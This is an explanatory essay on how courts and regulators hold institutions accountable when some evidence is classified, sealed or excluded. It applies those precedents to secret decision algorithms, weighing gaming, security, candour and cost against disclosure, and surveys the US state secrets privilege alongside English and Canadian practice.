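# Oversight Based on Partial Information: Classified, Sealed and Excluded Evidence in Legal Accountability

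## What partial information means in law, and who is kept from seeing what

Oversight based on partial information means judging conduct when at least one of the people involved cannot see all the relevant facts. Courts do this routinely. A government agency may defend a lawsuit with documents that the plaintiff is not allowed to read, and a judge may keep a jury from hearing about evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. Lawyers have developed detailed rules about who may see what and how to reach a fair decision anyway. These rules also interest people outside the courts who want to know whether an institution can be held accountable for a decision system it keeps secret.

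In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued that oversight can work without full disclosure. They were writing about software that makes decisions about people, such as which tax returns to audit or who receives a visa. They observed that American law and policy sometimes equate oversight with showing the overseer everything, which makes accountability without full disclosure sound odd. Yet the legal system regularly achieves it. The law restricts classified information to protect national security and seals juvenile records so that youthful mistakes do not follow a person for life. Judges refuse to admit evidence that is unscientific, inflammatory, illegally obtained or hearsay (roughly, a second-hand report of what somebody said). They concluded that all the rules of evidence could count as precedent for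 the idea that "optimal oversight does not require full information".

In the same pages, Kroll and colleagues called it socially unacceptable to disclose nothing about the basis of a decision. They wanted owners of secret software to adopt mathematical methods that prove facts about a program without revealing it, and suggested that lawmakers could require owners who did not to disclose their code and inputs, at least to courts. In a conference summary with the same title, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) described the aim as linking what the owner discloses to what the owner hides, so that an overseer can draw reliable conclusions about the hidden part.

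They also had a reason to think full disclosure would not be enough. Suppose a lottery program gives each applicant a random number and the lowest numbers win. The agency publishes the code, the list of applicants and the results. An official could still have run the program fifty times and kept the run that favoured a friend, and the published material would not show it.

The legal precedents therefore serve only to counter the intuition, in this argument, that an overseer has to see everything. How well they counter it depends on who sees what in each precedent.

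### Accountability to whom

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many writers on algorithms have adopted this definition, which is narrower than everyday usage, where "accountable" often means little more than "well behaved". The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior. It need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement often has to leave the remedy to parliament. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

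Publishing documents does not meet this definition, because it does not guarantee that any particular body will examine them. It also seems to follow that a forum can hold an institution to account in private, provided the forum knows enough to ask good questions and judge the answers.

Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum that a public body may face (political, legal, administrative, professional and social) and notes that they generally want different information and apply different criteria. How much information is enough therefore varies by forum, and "partial information" means little until somebody specifies for whom it is partial. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) draws on earlier work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford to make a similar point about AI, that calls for transparency stay abstract unless they specify the audience and the question it wants answered.

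Recent work on AI keeps the core of the definition. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks whether a forum can request information, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction, and finds that for too many of today's AI systems it cannot. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, sets out five elements, all of which the relation needs: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for calling the actor to explain, and consequences. The inclusion of standards matters for secrecy because a forum may still be able to judge without one fact, but is in a much worse position if it has not seen the rule it is supposed to apply.

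### The basic legal terms

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other in a stage called discovery. The federal rule, reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 26*, covers any matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged. A privilege is a legal right to withhold relevant information, such as what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. Under another part of the rule, reprinted in a Florida State University law library guide, a party that withholds material as privileged must claim the privilege openly and describe the material well enough for the other side to assess the claim.

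If the other side does contest it, the judge may examine the material in camera. According to the federal courts' glossary, as given on Public.Law's *in camera* page, the phrase is Latin for "in a judge's chambers" and means in private, often away from the jury and the public. Lawyers for both sides may still attend. Ex parte review is more drastic because the judge hears one side while the other is absent. Some reviews of secret evidence are both in camera and ex parte, so the judge is the only person in the room with a reason to look for mistakes in the government's account.

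A protective order lets a party see sensitive material but limits what the party may do with it. Sealing keeps a court record from the public, though the parties may have it. The legal standards for the two differ, and US rule-makers have spent several years considering amendments to clarify that a protective order does not by itself justify filing under seal, according to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). In redaction, the filer blacks out particular names or passages and leaves the rest readable. Under *Rule 5.2*, the federal rule on privacy in court filings, the filer may also submit an unredacted copy under seal, which the court must keep, so a later judge can check what was redacted.

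Exclusion has a different purpose. It keeps evidence out of the decision by withholding it from the factfinder, the judge or jury that decides what happened.

### Who usually sees the material

The table compares the three legal practices with the ordinary secrecy around a company's or agency's algorithm. The affected party is the person whose interests are at stake in the decision. An outside inspector is any independent body outside the trial, such as a legislative committee, an auditor or an appeal court. The entries describe the usual position, though individual cases differ.

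| Material | Affected party | Judge | Factfinder | Outside inspector | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified evidence | Usually not; sometimes a summary, or access for a cleared lawyer | Usually, in private | Sometimes, often only a summary | Sometimes, e.g. a congressional committee | No |
| Sealed record | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is evidence in the case | Sometimes, e.g. a probation department | No |
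| Excluded evidence | Yes | Yes | No, where a jury decides | Yes, on appeal | Often |
| Secret algorithm | No | Only if a lawsuit brings it to court | Rarely | Rarely | No |

The laws that Kroll and his co-authors cited withhold information from some people but not others. For classified information, they cited section 798 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute that punishes disclosing secrets about codes and communications intelligence with up to ten years in prison. It gives judges no guidance on how to run a trial, so it is weak support for a claim about evidence. However, it expressly permits anyone to give the information to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it, so a forum outside the executive can still see it.

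One example of juvenile sealing is a New York law, published by the New York State Senate as *Youthful offender procedure* (2021), which seals the court file "though only with respect to the public". The seal does not apply to a pending felony charge or, generally, to a young person with an earlier conviction. If the court then makes a youthful offender finding, which replaces the conviction, *Youthful offender adjudication* (2021), a companion section, makes the official records confidential. The young person can still get them from the court, and so can the institution that holds the young person and the corrections and probation departments that need them for their work. A designated official at the young person's school receives notice of the finding but no other records.

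Excluded evidence is less secret than classified or sealed evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Congress, December 2024), the judge decides what is admissible and, in doing so, need not follow the evidence rules except those on privilege, so the judge can consider material the jury will never hear. A party that wants to appeal an exclusion must normally tell the court what the evidence was, in a statement called an offer of proof, so that the appeal court has something to review. Wiretaps are a partial exception to this openness. Under the statute quoted in *United States v. Sklaroff* (OpenJurist), when someone asks a court to suppress an intercepted call, the judge has discretion over how much of the recording that person or their lawyer may inspect.

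### Where the analogy is weak

When a judge excludes a document, both sides normally know what is in it because they have just argued about it, so the jury's ignorance does little harm to oversight. With a secret algorithm, only the owner may know how it works. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected intellectual property. In a talk abstract on Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms* page, Kroll notes that an oversight authority has little assurance that the rules an institution presents are the rules it applied to actual people.

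Access also does not guarantee understanding. A judge who opens a sealed juvenile file can read it, but may not understand a complex model. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish deliberate commercial secrecy from opacity that would remain after disclosure, because some processes make sense only to specialists and some models work in ways that do not match human reasoning at all. Even the owner cannot produce a record of steps that nobody thought to record. A "yes" in the judge's column would therefore indicate less understanding for a complex model than for a sealed file.

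The kind of thing withheld often differs too. In a trial, the law is public and the missing item is usually a piece of evidence. When an algorithm is withheld, the missing item may be the rule that decides the case, which is the most harmful thing to withhold from a forum.

It also matters whom the secrecy protects. New York's seal protects a young defendant from the public, while the secrecy of an algorithm often protects the institution that is supposed to answer for its decisions. Of the three legal practices, only classified evidence regularly involves a secret held by the body under scrutiny, so it is the closest precedent for a secret algorithm. Excluded evidence is a much more distant precedent, although it supplies most of the examples in the original argument.

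Courts often decide on partial information, which shows that they can, and perhaps that they must, but not that they decide better that way. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) addresses whether limited information can be better, using a mathematical model in which an overseer can learn only a limited amount about a complex prediction function that somebody else designed. It finds that restricting the designer to functions simple enough for full transparency is inefficient as long as the bias from the designer's different aims is small relative to the uncertainty about the true state of the world. Audits after the fact can improve matters, by an amount that depends on their design.

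This result gives some support to the claim of Kroll and his co-authors, but it no longer holds when the designer's aims are far from the overseer's, which is when people most want oversight. The model also concerns a different drawback of transparency, which is that simple functions lose complexity that may be useful. The legal practices, by contrast, exist to stop a secret from getting out or to keep evidence from a jury.

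### Five questions to ask of each practice

Whether a given practice is a good precedent depends on details that the word "partial" hides. Five questions bring most of them out.

- Who chose what to withhold? A legislature wrote New York's sealing rule in advance, for everyone. Under section 798, information is classified because a government agency designated it so, and that agency may be the one whose conduct is in dispute. The owner of an algorithm usually decides alone.
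- Who has read the material and is independent of whoever chose to withhold it? This might be a judge, a committee or a cleared lawyer. It matters whether that reader heard from anyone who wanted to challenge the secrecy.
- What did the excluded person get in its place? It can be a description of each privileged document, a redacted copy, a summary or nothing. A replacement is useful to the extent that the person can answer the case with it.
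- What follows if the institution refuses to disclose? On Bovens's definition there is no accountability without possible consequences. If refusal costs nothing, an institution with something to hide will refuse.
- When does the secrecy end? A New York court that declines to treat a defendant as a youthful offender must order the file unsealed, as the New York State Senate's text provides, and the case continues in the ordinary way. A trade secret has no such date, and its owner can keep it for as long as it stays secret.

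## Deciding whether there is a good reason to withhold

A result in statistics puts the burden of argument on anyone who wants to withhold information. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) compared sources of evidence about an unknown fact. He called these sources experiments, a term that covers anything whose results depend on the truth with known probabilities, such as an audit or a medical test. Experiment A is more informative than B if, in every possible decision, a person who has A can achieve any expected result that B would allow. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the person could imitate B by adding random noise to A. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that someone with the better signal can always throw part of it away. Blackwell also proved the converse, first for questions with two possible answers and then, in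 1953, for the general case.

A lone, rational decision maker therefore never does worse, on average, with more information. At worst they ignore it.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 companies, 30 of which have breached a rule. It must clear or penalise each one, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With no other information, it should clear them all, which is wrong in 30 cases. Now suppose it has a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signal flags 24 of the 30 violators and 14 of the 70 innocent companies. A regulator that follows it misses 6 violators and penalises 14 innocent companies, so it makes 20 mistakes instead of 30.

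Suppose the regulator then publishes how the signal works, and half of the 24 violators it would have caught avoid the flag.

| | Violators flagged | Innocent companies flagged | Chance that a flag means a breach | Mistakes if the regulator follows the signal | Fewest mistakes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | – | – | – | 30 |
| Secret signal | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 63% | 20 | 20 |
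| Published signal | 12 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 46% | 32 | 30 |

After publication, even a flagged company is more likely innocent than guilty, so the regulator does best to clear everyone again, and the signal is useless. If fewer than 10 of the 24 escaped, the published signal would still be useful, though less so than before.

This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which compares signals of fixed quality, because publication made this signal worse. The published signal is a noisy version of the secret one. The regulator could have reproduced the published signal's error rates by randomly ignoring about 53% of the secret signal's flags and flagging about 13% of the companies that had none. The harm came from the companies finding out how the signal worked, not from the regulator's own knowledge.

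A case for withholding therefore needs a reason that the theorem does not cover. Other people may react to the disclosure or be harmed by it, the decision maker may not be fully rational, or the information may be expensive. Most of these are reasons to keep the material from particular people rather than from the forum.

### Gaming

The companies in the example were gaming the signal by changing how they looked to the regulator without changing what they did. Kroll and colleagues use tax audits as a leading example. The IRS, the US tax agency, may look for features that went along with evasion in returns it audited earlier. If it published those features, evaders could remove them from their returns and keep evading, and the features would no longer predict evasion. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends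 to collapse once somebody uses it for control.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game a decision system only in a narrow range of situations, even when its owner discloses a great deal. They would ask how closely the system's proxies (the measurable features it relies on) are tied to what the decision maker really wants to know, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

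An example from their later work shows how the tests relate. A charity wants to hire people devoted to community service and uses past volunteering as a proxy. If it requires five years at ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone without that devotion would volunteer that much. If it requires only a single ten-hour stint, many people would do it just to get the job. But the short stint is a poor proxy even if nobody games it, because people volunteer for a few hours for many reasons.

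The last test matters because not every reaction to disclosure is gaming. If the twelve companies in the example had avoided the flag by obeying the rule, publication would have prevented twelve breaches. People may also use what they learn to correct a mistake in their own case, which improves the decision.

The tax case seems to pass all three tests. The telltale signs are only loosely connected to evasion, some are probably easy to remove, and an evader who removes them escapes a deserved audit. So Kroll and his co-authors picked a good example, but it justifies less secrecy than it first appears to. Taxpayers cannot alter the agency's choice of objective, the data it learned from or its past error rates, so publishing those would not help anyone evade. Kroll and his co-authors come close to conceding this in a footnote, which says that weak and easily altered proxies are more likely targets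 than features that are hard to change, such as annual income.

They also describe a defence that needs no secret rule. If the agency picks some returns at random, an evader can reduce the risk of an audit but never remove it.

In 2026 Cofone and Strandburg made a proposal based on their doubts. Institutions have their own motives for secrecy, and one that had skimped on its software would be unlikely to admit it when arguing against disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore require institutions that use software for socially important decisions to disclose how often it wrongly favours and wrongly harms people in each group, and how its outcomes are distributed. Strong disparities between groups, or errors mostly of one kind without a good social reason, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the institution could try to rebut. The pattern of errors can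 also show that an argument for secrecy is weak. If an agency argues that disclosure would let people game its software, but the software already lets many undeserving people through, the agency is worried about a kind of error that it otherwise seems to tolerate.

They accept that some claims about gaming are sound, mainly for moderately accurate software. Sometimes the best available rule is a secret one that people could game if they knew it, and its details should then go to an oversight body instead of the public.

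The proposal suits the regulator in the example, which could, without helping violators avoid detection, announce that its signal catches 24 of 30 violators and wrongly flags 14 of 70 innocent companies. The proposal is harder to apply where an institution does not know its error rates. A tax agency learns the truth mostly about returns it audits, so it may have little idea how many evaders it misses. Cofone and Strandburg would accept estimates and would treat failure to produce any as a warning sign. Random audits would also help, since they reveal evasion among returns the software would not have flagged.

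### Security and harm to third parties

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat distinguishes two kinds of argument for secrecy. The third-party rationale, as he calls it, is that whatever an overseer learns may also reach an outsider who will use it to do harm. An agency rationale concerns the behaviour of the person being overseen, and is discussed below under candour.

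The national security argument for withholding a document is that its contents might reach third parties who could use them to do harm. Even a dull document can be dangerous to release if it shows that the government has an informant in a certain office or can read messages sent over a certain channel. The strength of the argument therefore depends on who would receive the document. It is strong against publication, weaker against disclosure to a lawyer with a security clearance, and weaker still against disclosure to a judge who reads the document in a secure room.

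A reason to withhold can also fade with time. Prat mentions a proposal by the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make investment funds disclose their holdings more often. The funds objected, and rivals could indeed copy a fund's trades or trade ahead of it. The proposal therefore let funds delay disclosure, usually by sixty days, which its drafters judged long enough to remove the danger. A delay hinders oversight much less than permanent secrecy, but it would not protect an informant, who may be in danger for life.

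Disclosure can sometimes expose a bystander's private information. To explain fully why it refused one applicant, a lender might have to reveal the finances of others, and Kroll and his co-authors note that even the fact of a tax audit can be sensitive. Juvenile records are sealed for a similar reason. Protecting privacy seldom requires withholding a whole document, because removing names and identifying details is often enough. The person protected can also waive the protection, so an institution that invokes it against that person's wishes probably has some other motive. Companies make a related argument for trade secrets, but that secrecy protects the party under scrutiny.

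### Candour

People may speak less honestly, or not at all, if they expect others to read what they said. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 1974 in the case about President Nixon's White House tapes, writing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances" (quoted in Prat). The Court still ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes.

Prat's model shows how observation can make an honest expert less useful. The expert wants to appear able, and the employer cannot tie pay to results. To illustrate the numbers, imagine a security analyst who must report whether a threat is real. Real and false threats are equally common, and half of all analysts are good. Good analysts recognise every real threat but can only guess when the threat is false. Bad analysts always guess. An analyst whose information points to a real threat is therefore good with probability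 3/5, compared with 1/3 for one whose information points to a false threat.

If the employer reads the reports, an analyst who privately thinks the threat is false will be tempted to call it real, because good analysts say that more often. In equilibrium, the reports no longer depend on what the analysts know and are right half the time. If the employer learns only whether each report proved right, an analyst can look good only by being right, so analysts report what they believe and are right 5/8 of the time. The employer also learns something about which analysts are able, which it could not do when the reports carried no information.

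Prat concludes that disclosing the consequences of a decision helps the overseer, but disclosing the action itself can hurt. Disclosing the action hurts only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good analysts could also recognise false threats at least three-quarters of the time, analysts would still report honestly and the employer would gain by reading the reports.

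Fear of a visible failure discourages conformism, so an employer who can reliably observe consequences can see more of the actions with less risk of encouraging conformism. Prat infers that institutions should keep a decision private until its consequences become visible. He cites a survey by Maurice Frankel, which found that all of the thirty-odd countries with open government codes allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. However, once the analyst has reported, the employer always gains by looking, so a promise not to look needs something to enforce it, such as a statute.

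This argument for protecting internal advice is reasonable but limited. Prat notes that pension funds, whose clients question managers about strategy, had performed worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns, but this evidence is only suggestive. More important for accountability, the model assumes that an expert has only a lack of talent to hide. It therefore leaves out a reason an overseer may have for looking at actions, which is suspicion of bribery or abuse.

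Air accident investigation has some of the most detailed rules for protecting candour. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets them out in Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation. States must use material such as witness statements, cockpit recordings and investigators' opinions only for the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely damage to that investigation and future ones. The investigators see all of this material and normally publish a report on the causes.

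American law draws finer distinctions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, may not publish cockpit recordings, but the US Code requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. When people volunteer safety information outside an accident investigation, the Board must keep it confidential if it finds that disclosure "would inhibit the voluntary provision of that type of information" (US Code, 2019).

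The US Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* also generally stops litigants from using discovery to obtain the unpublished parts of a transcript. A judge can allow further discovery, after examining the material in private, if a party needs it for a fair trial. A court can admit a recording as evidence only under seal, but the Board can still draw on recordings in its safety recommendations.

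The candour argument is stronger for volunteered information than for recordings. A mechanic who fears publicity can choose not to report a mistake, but pilots cannot switch the recorder off at will, although they may talk less freely near it. *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores, 2026) reports that in May 2026 NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave three reasons for the ban on releasing recordings: privacy, the integrity of investigations, and respect for victims and their families.

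She was responding to a failure of partial disclosure. After a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville in November 2025, killing 15 people, investigators tried to identify a ringing noise on the cockpit recording. They published a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and members of the public turned it back into audio of the crew's last 30 seconds. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that one man, who told reporters he knew nothing about audio, did this in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not post his version, but others posted theirs. The NTSB temporarily closed the public files of all its investigations, and 41 were still under review at the end of May. An institution that withholds only part of a record therefore has to check what people can reconstruct from the rest, and repeat the check as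 tools improve.

Medicine has a comparable scheme. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports of errors and near misses to specialised safety organisations, and these reports are generally privileged and confidential. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, so a patient who sues can still get the original facts, but usually not the hospital's frank discussion of them.

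It is hard to establish whether such promises increase reporting. In Denmark, air traffic controllers filed many more incident reports after a 2001 law made the reports confidential, but the law also largely freed controllers from punishment for what they reported. The increase suggests that the two protections together encouraged reporting, but it does not show how much of the effect was due to confidentiality.

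### Bias and cost

Unlike Blackwell's decision maker, who weighs every piece of evidence correctly, jurors may give far too much weight to a defendant's earlier crimes. This is one reason courts keep some evidence from juries, though not from the judge.

The theorem also assumes that information is free. In the example, the secret signal prevents ten mistakes per hundred companies, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than those mistakes. Reading the information also takes effort. Kroll and his co-authors expect that people who tried to audit automated decisions about themselves would be overwhelmed by material that few could interpret. Expense can justify producing less material or having an expert examine a sample, but expense alone does not justify refusing someone who is willing to pay for the work.

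### Matching the withholding to the reason

Institutions often give several of these reasons at once, and each supports a different restriction. The checklist pairs each reason with what an institution should have to show and the least it could withhold and still deal with the problem. An institution that cannot show what the middle column requires has not rebutted the presumption in favor of disclosure that follows from Blackwell's theorem.

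| Reason | What the institution should have to show | Narrowest withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | People could cheaply change a particular feature, and the change would lead to wrong decisions | Keep that feature from the people being judged; publish error rates, objectives and data sources; show an independent inspector the rest |
| Sources and security | A particular recipient could misuse the material or pass it on | Keep it from that recipient until the danger has passed; let a judge read it in private |
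| Harm to third parties | Disclosure would hurt an identifiable person who has not agreed to it | Remove names and identifying details |
| Loss of candour | People would stop volunteering information, or would shade their advice | Protect the report or discussion, but not the underlying facts; release advice once the results of the decision are visible |
| Bias in the factfinder | The evidence would probably mislead this factfinder more than it informed them | Keep it from the factfinder only |
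| Cost | Producing the material would cost more than the better decision is worth | Provide a sample or summary, and the rest to anyone who will bear the expense |

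## Testing the government's claim that evidence is secret

When the government claims in a lawsuit that a document must stay secret, the document could embarrass the department making the claim. American courts handle such claims under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Judges developed the privilege case by case, and Congress has never passed a general statute on it.

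### The steps of a claim

The Supreme Court set out the modern procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. This puts a senior official's name on the claim and makes it harder for junior officials to use the privilege routinely.

The judge then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. The government has the burden of showing this, but judges defer heavily to its predictions. These two rules are in tension, and courts vary in which they stress.

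Next, the judge decides whether to read the material. Under *Reynolds*, this depends on how much the other side needs the material. If the need is weak, a plausible sworn statement may be enough, and the judge should not insist on looking, even alone in chambers. If the need is strong, the judge should probe further. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need can overcome the privilege.

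If the claim succeeds, the evidence drops out and the case continues without it. Courts end the whole case in three situations:

- The plaintiff cannot prove the claim without the secret evidence.
- The defendant cannot present a valid defence without it.
- Any trial would carry too great a risk of exposing the secret.

### The accident report in *Reynolds*

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including three civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

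The Secretary of the Air Force claimed privilege, saying that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force offered instead to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents in private. When it refused, he treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court agreed.

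The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Vinson reasoned that the country was rearming, that air power and new electronics were central to its defence, and that a report on this crash might well mention the secret equipment. The offer of crew testimony also weakened the widows' claim to need the report. No judge at any level had read the report. The widows later settled for $170,000.

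The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead observers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and a failure to make modifications that had been ordered to stop the engines from overheating, but it did not explain how the secret equipment worked.

The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the judges in 1953, and lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeal court held that the Secretary's statement could be read as a claim about the whole aircraft and its mission, not only the electronics. On that reading it was not a lie, since details of how a B-29 failed might have interested an enemy. This reasoning is less convincing because the Soviet Union had already copied the B-29 from planes that landed in Siberia during the war, although the copies would not have shown what the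 Americans had changed since.

In the leading American precedent on how to test a secrecy claim, nobody tested the claim against the document. For oversight, whether the Secretary lied matters less than what a judge could have achieved by reading the report privately. The judge could have seen that most of it concerned engines and procedures, and could have asked the Air Force which passages were dangerous to disclose. Even on the government's account, it is hard to see why the widows could not have had a copy with those passages blacked out.

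### When the secret ends the case

An older rule stops some lawsuits before any evidence comes up. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of William Lloyd sued for money that he said President Lincoln had promised him, at $200 a month, for spying on the Confederacy. The Supreme Court held that nobody could bring such a claim, because both sides to a spying contract must have understood that it would stay secret forever. The rule is narrow but harsh, because the judge dismisses the case without examining any document or assessing whether disclosure would be dangerous.

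*Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) reached a similar result through the privilege. Five men alleged that the CIA had flown them to secret prisons and to foreign governments that tortured them, and that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights. A federal appeal court dismissed the case by six to five. The majority had read the government's classified filings and concluded that even if the men could make their case from public sources, Jeppesen could not defend itself without risking disclosure of secrets. It suggested that the men might seek compensation from the executive or Congress. Judges who read secret evidence privately may therefore still dismiss a case without a hearing, though they at least know what the evidence contains.

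In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether something widely known could still be a state secret. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a CIA site in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the site existed. The Supreme Court still upheld the privilege, because the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation, and foreign intelligence services might cooperate less if they could not trust the CIA to keep secrets.

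American judges may read the evidence behind a secrecy claim but have no firm duty to do so, and the justices differed on when they should. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2025), a brief filed in a later case, collects their positions. Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor, who dissented, thought that courts may and often should read the evidence. Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett would allow it in some circumstances if the person requesting the evidence had shown a strong need for it. The plurality accepted that a court must sometimes read it.

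In *FBI v. Fazaga*, also from 2022, three Muslim men in Southern California alleged that the FBI had used a paid informant to spy on people because of their religion. A federal law lets judges examine surveillance material in private to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this law did not displace the state secrets privilege, and sent the case back.

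The appeal court then revived some of the claims, and the dispute moved to what a judge may do with privileged evidence after reading it. Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) explains that the appeal court accepted that the FBI had properly claimed the privilege, but held that the FBI had not shown that losing the evidence would deprive it of a valid defence. The government replied that a court should exclude privileged evidence rather than use it to decide who is right.

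A judge who reads the secret file to see whether the defence is valid is partly deciding the case on evidence that the plaintiffs cannot answer, but one who does not read it may have to dismiss a good claim because of a defence that would have failed. Reading the file seems less bad, since the plaintiffs lose nothing that they would not also lose through dismissal. The Supreme Court did not settle the question. In April 2026 it set aside the appeal court's decision and ordered the trial court to reconsider, because the government said the informant had withdrawn his account of religious targeting.

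### Weighing secrecy against justice

British judges once had even less control than American ones. In *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942), the families of men who died in the submarine *Thetis* asked for its plans, and the House of Lords held that a minister's objection to disclosure was conclusive. It abandoned that rule in *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), in which a probationary constable acquitted of stealing a torch had sued a superintendent for malicious prosecution. The Home Secretary objected to producing reports on the constable, arguing that documents of that class should always stay confidential. The judges held that the decision was theirs, read the reports in private, and ordered disclosure.

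Under the doctrine now called public interest immunity, an English judge in a civil case weighs the harm disclosure would cause against the harm withholding the evidence would do to justice. The judge can therefore order disclosure despite a real danger if the need for the evidence is strong enough, which *Reynolds* does not allow.

Binyam Mohamed, the first-named plaintiff in *Jeppesen*, also litigated in England. Seven paragraphs of a judgment there summarised what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. The Foreign Secretary wanted them left out of the published version because publishing them might lead the Americans to share less intelligence. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, partly because an American judge had by then described the treatment in public.

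English judges can weigh the harm that disclosure would do to national security against the need for evidence in a fair trial, but this power has little effect if they accept the minister's account of the harm. In *Balfour v Foreign Office* (1994), the Court of Appeal held that once a proper ministerial certificate shows a risk to national security, a judge should not go on to inspect the documents. In practice, English courts therefore differ less from courts without this power than the rules suggest.

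Under section 38 of the Canada Evidence Act, anyone who expects to disclose sensitive information in a proceeding must notify the Attorney General of Canada, and a designated Federal Court judge decides any dispute. The judge asks whether the information is relevant, whether disclosing it would injure international relations, national defence or national security, and, if so, whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. The judge can choose a form of disclosure that limits the injury, such as an extract, a summary or a written admission of the facts.

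In 2007 the Federal Court used these powers to release some passages the government had blacked out of an inquiry report on Maher Arar, a Canadian whom the United States had sent to Syria, where he was tortured. But the Attorney General can override a judge's order by personally issuing a certificate that forbids disclosure. The certificate lasts ten years and is subject to very limited review.

| | US state secrets privilege | English public interest immunity | Section 38 in Canada |
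|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | Head of the department | Usually a minister | Attorney General |
| Whether the judge reads the material | Sometimes, depending on need | Often, but less readily on national security | Normally |
| Whether need can outweigh a real danger | No | Yes | Yes, unless the Attorney General issues a certificate |
| What happens if the claim succeeds | The evidence drops out, and the case may end | The evidence drops out, unless a statute allows a closed hearing | The evidence stays secret, sometimes with a summary in its place |

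### How much deference the government deserves

The main argument for deference is that judges do not know what foreign intelligence services know. A date or a place name may look harmless to a judge but reveal a secret to someone who has related information. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. It is sound as a point about information, as the reconstruction of cockpit audio from a published picture showed. Another argument is that a judge who wrongly withholds a document can sometimes correct the error later, but nobody can take back a disclosure.

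The mosaic theory can justify withholding any document. If any fragment might matter to an unknown adversary, no judge can ever find a fragment harmless, and every claim of secrecy passes the test in *Reynolds*. A more useful version would require the official to explain what a reader could learn from this document that they could not learn already. The official would have to state the inference that worries the department, but not name the adversary's other sources.

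Judges also have experience with classified material. In 1974 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act so that judges could read classified records in private when somebody challenged the government's refusal to release them. Federal judges also approve intelligence surveillance and manage secret evidence in criminal trials. They may still be poor at predicting the harm from disclosure, but any inexperience is at least as good a reason to give them expert help as to keep documents from them.

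There is also evidence that officials classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a congressional subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified, which was an informed guess. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification from within the National Archives, produced a firmer figure in 2006. It audited records that agencies had removed from the Archives' open shelves on the ground that they were classified. In a sample of 1,353 records, it judged that 24% clearly should not have been withdrawn as classified and another 12% were questionable.

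These figures show that a classification marking is weak evidence of danger, so a judge who looks only at the marking has done little to test the government's claim. They do not give an error rate for the state secrets privilege, because the audit covered a disputed group of old records and a cabinet secretary should give more thought to a sworn claim than an official gives to stamping a memo.

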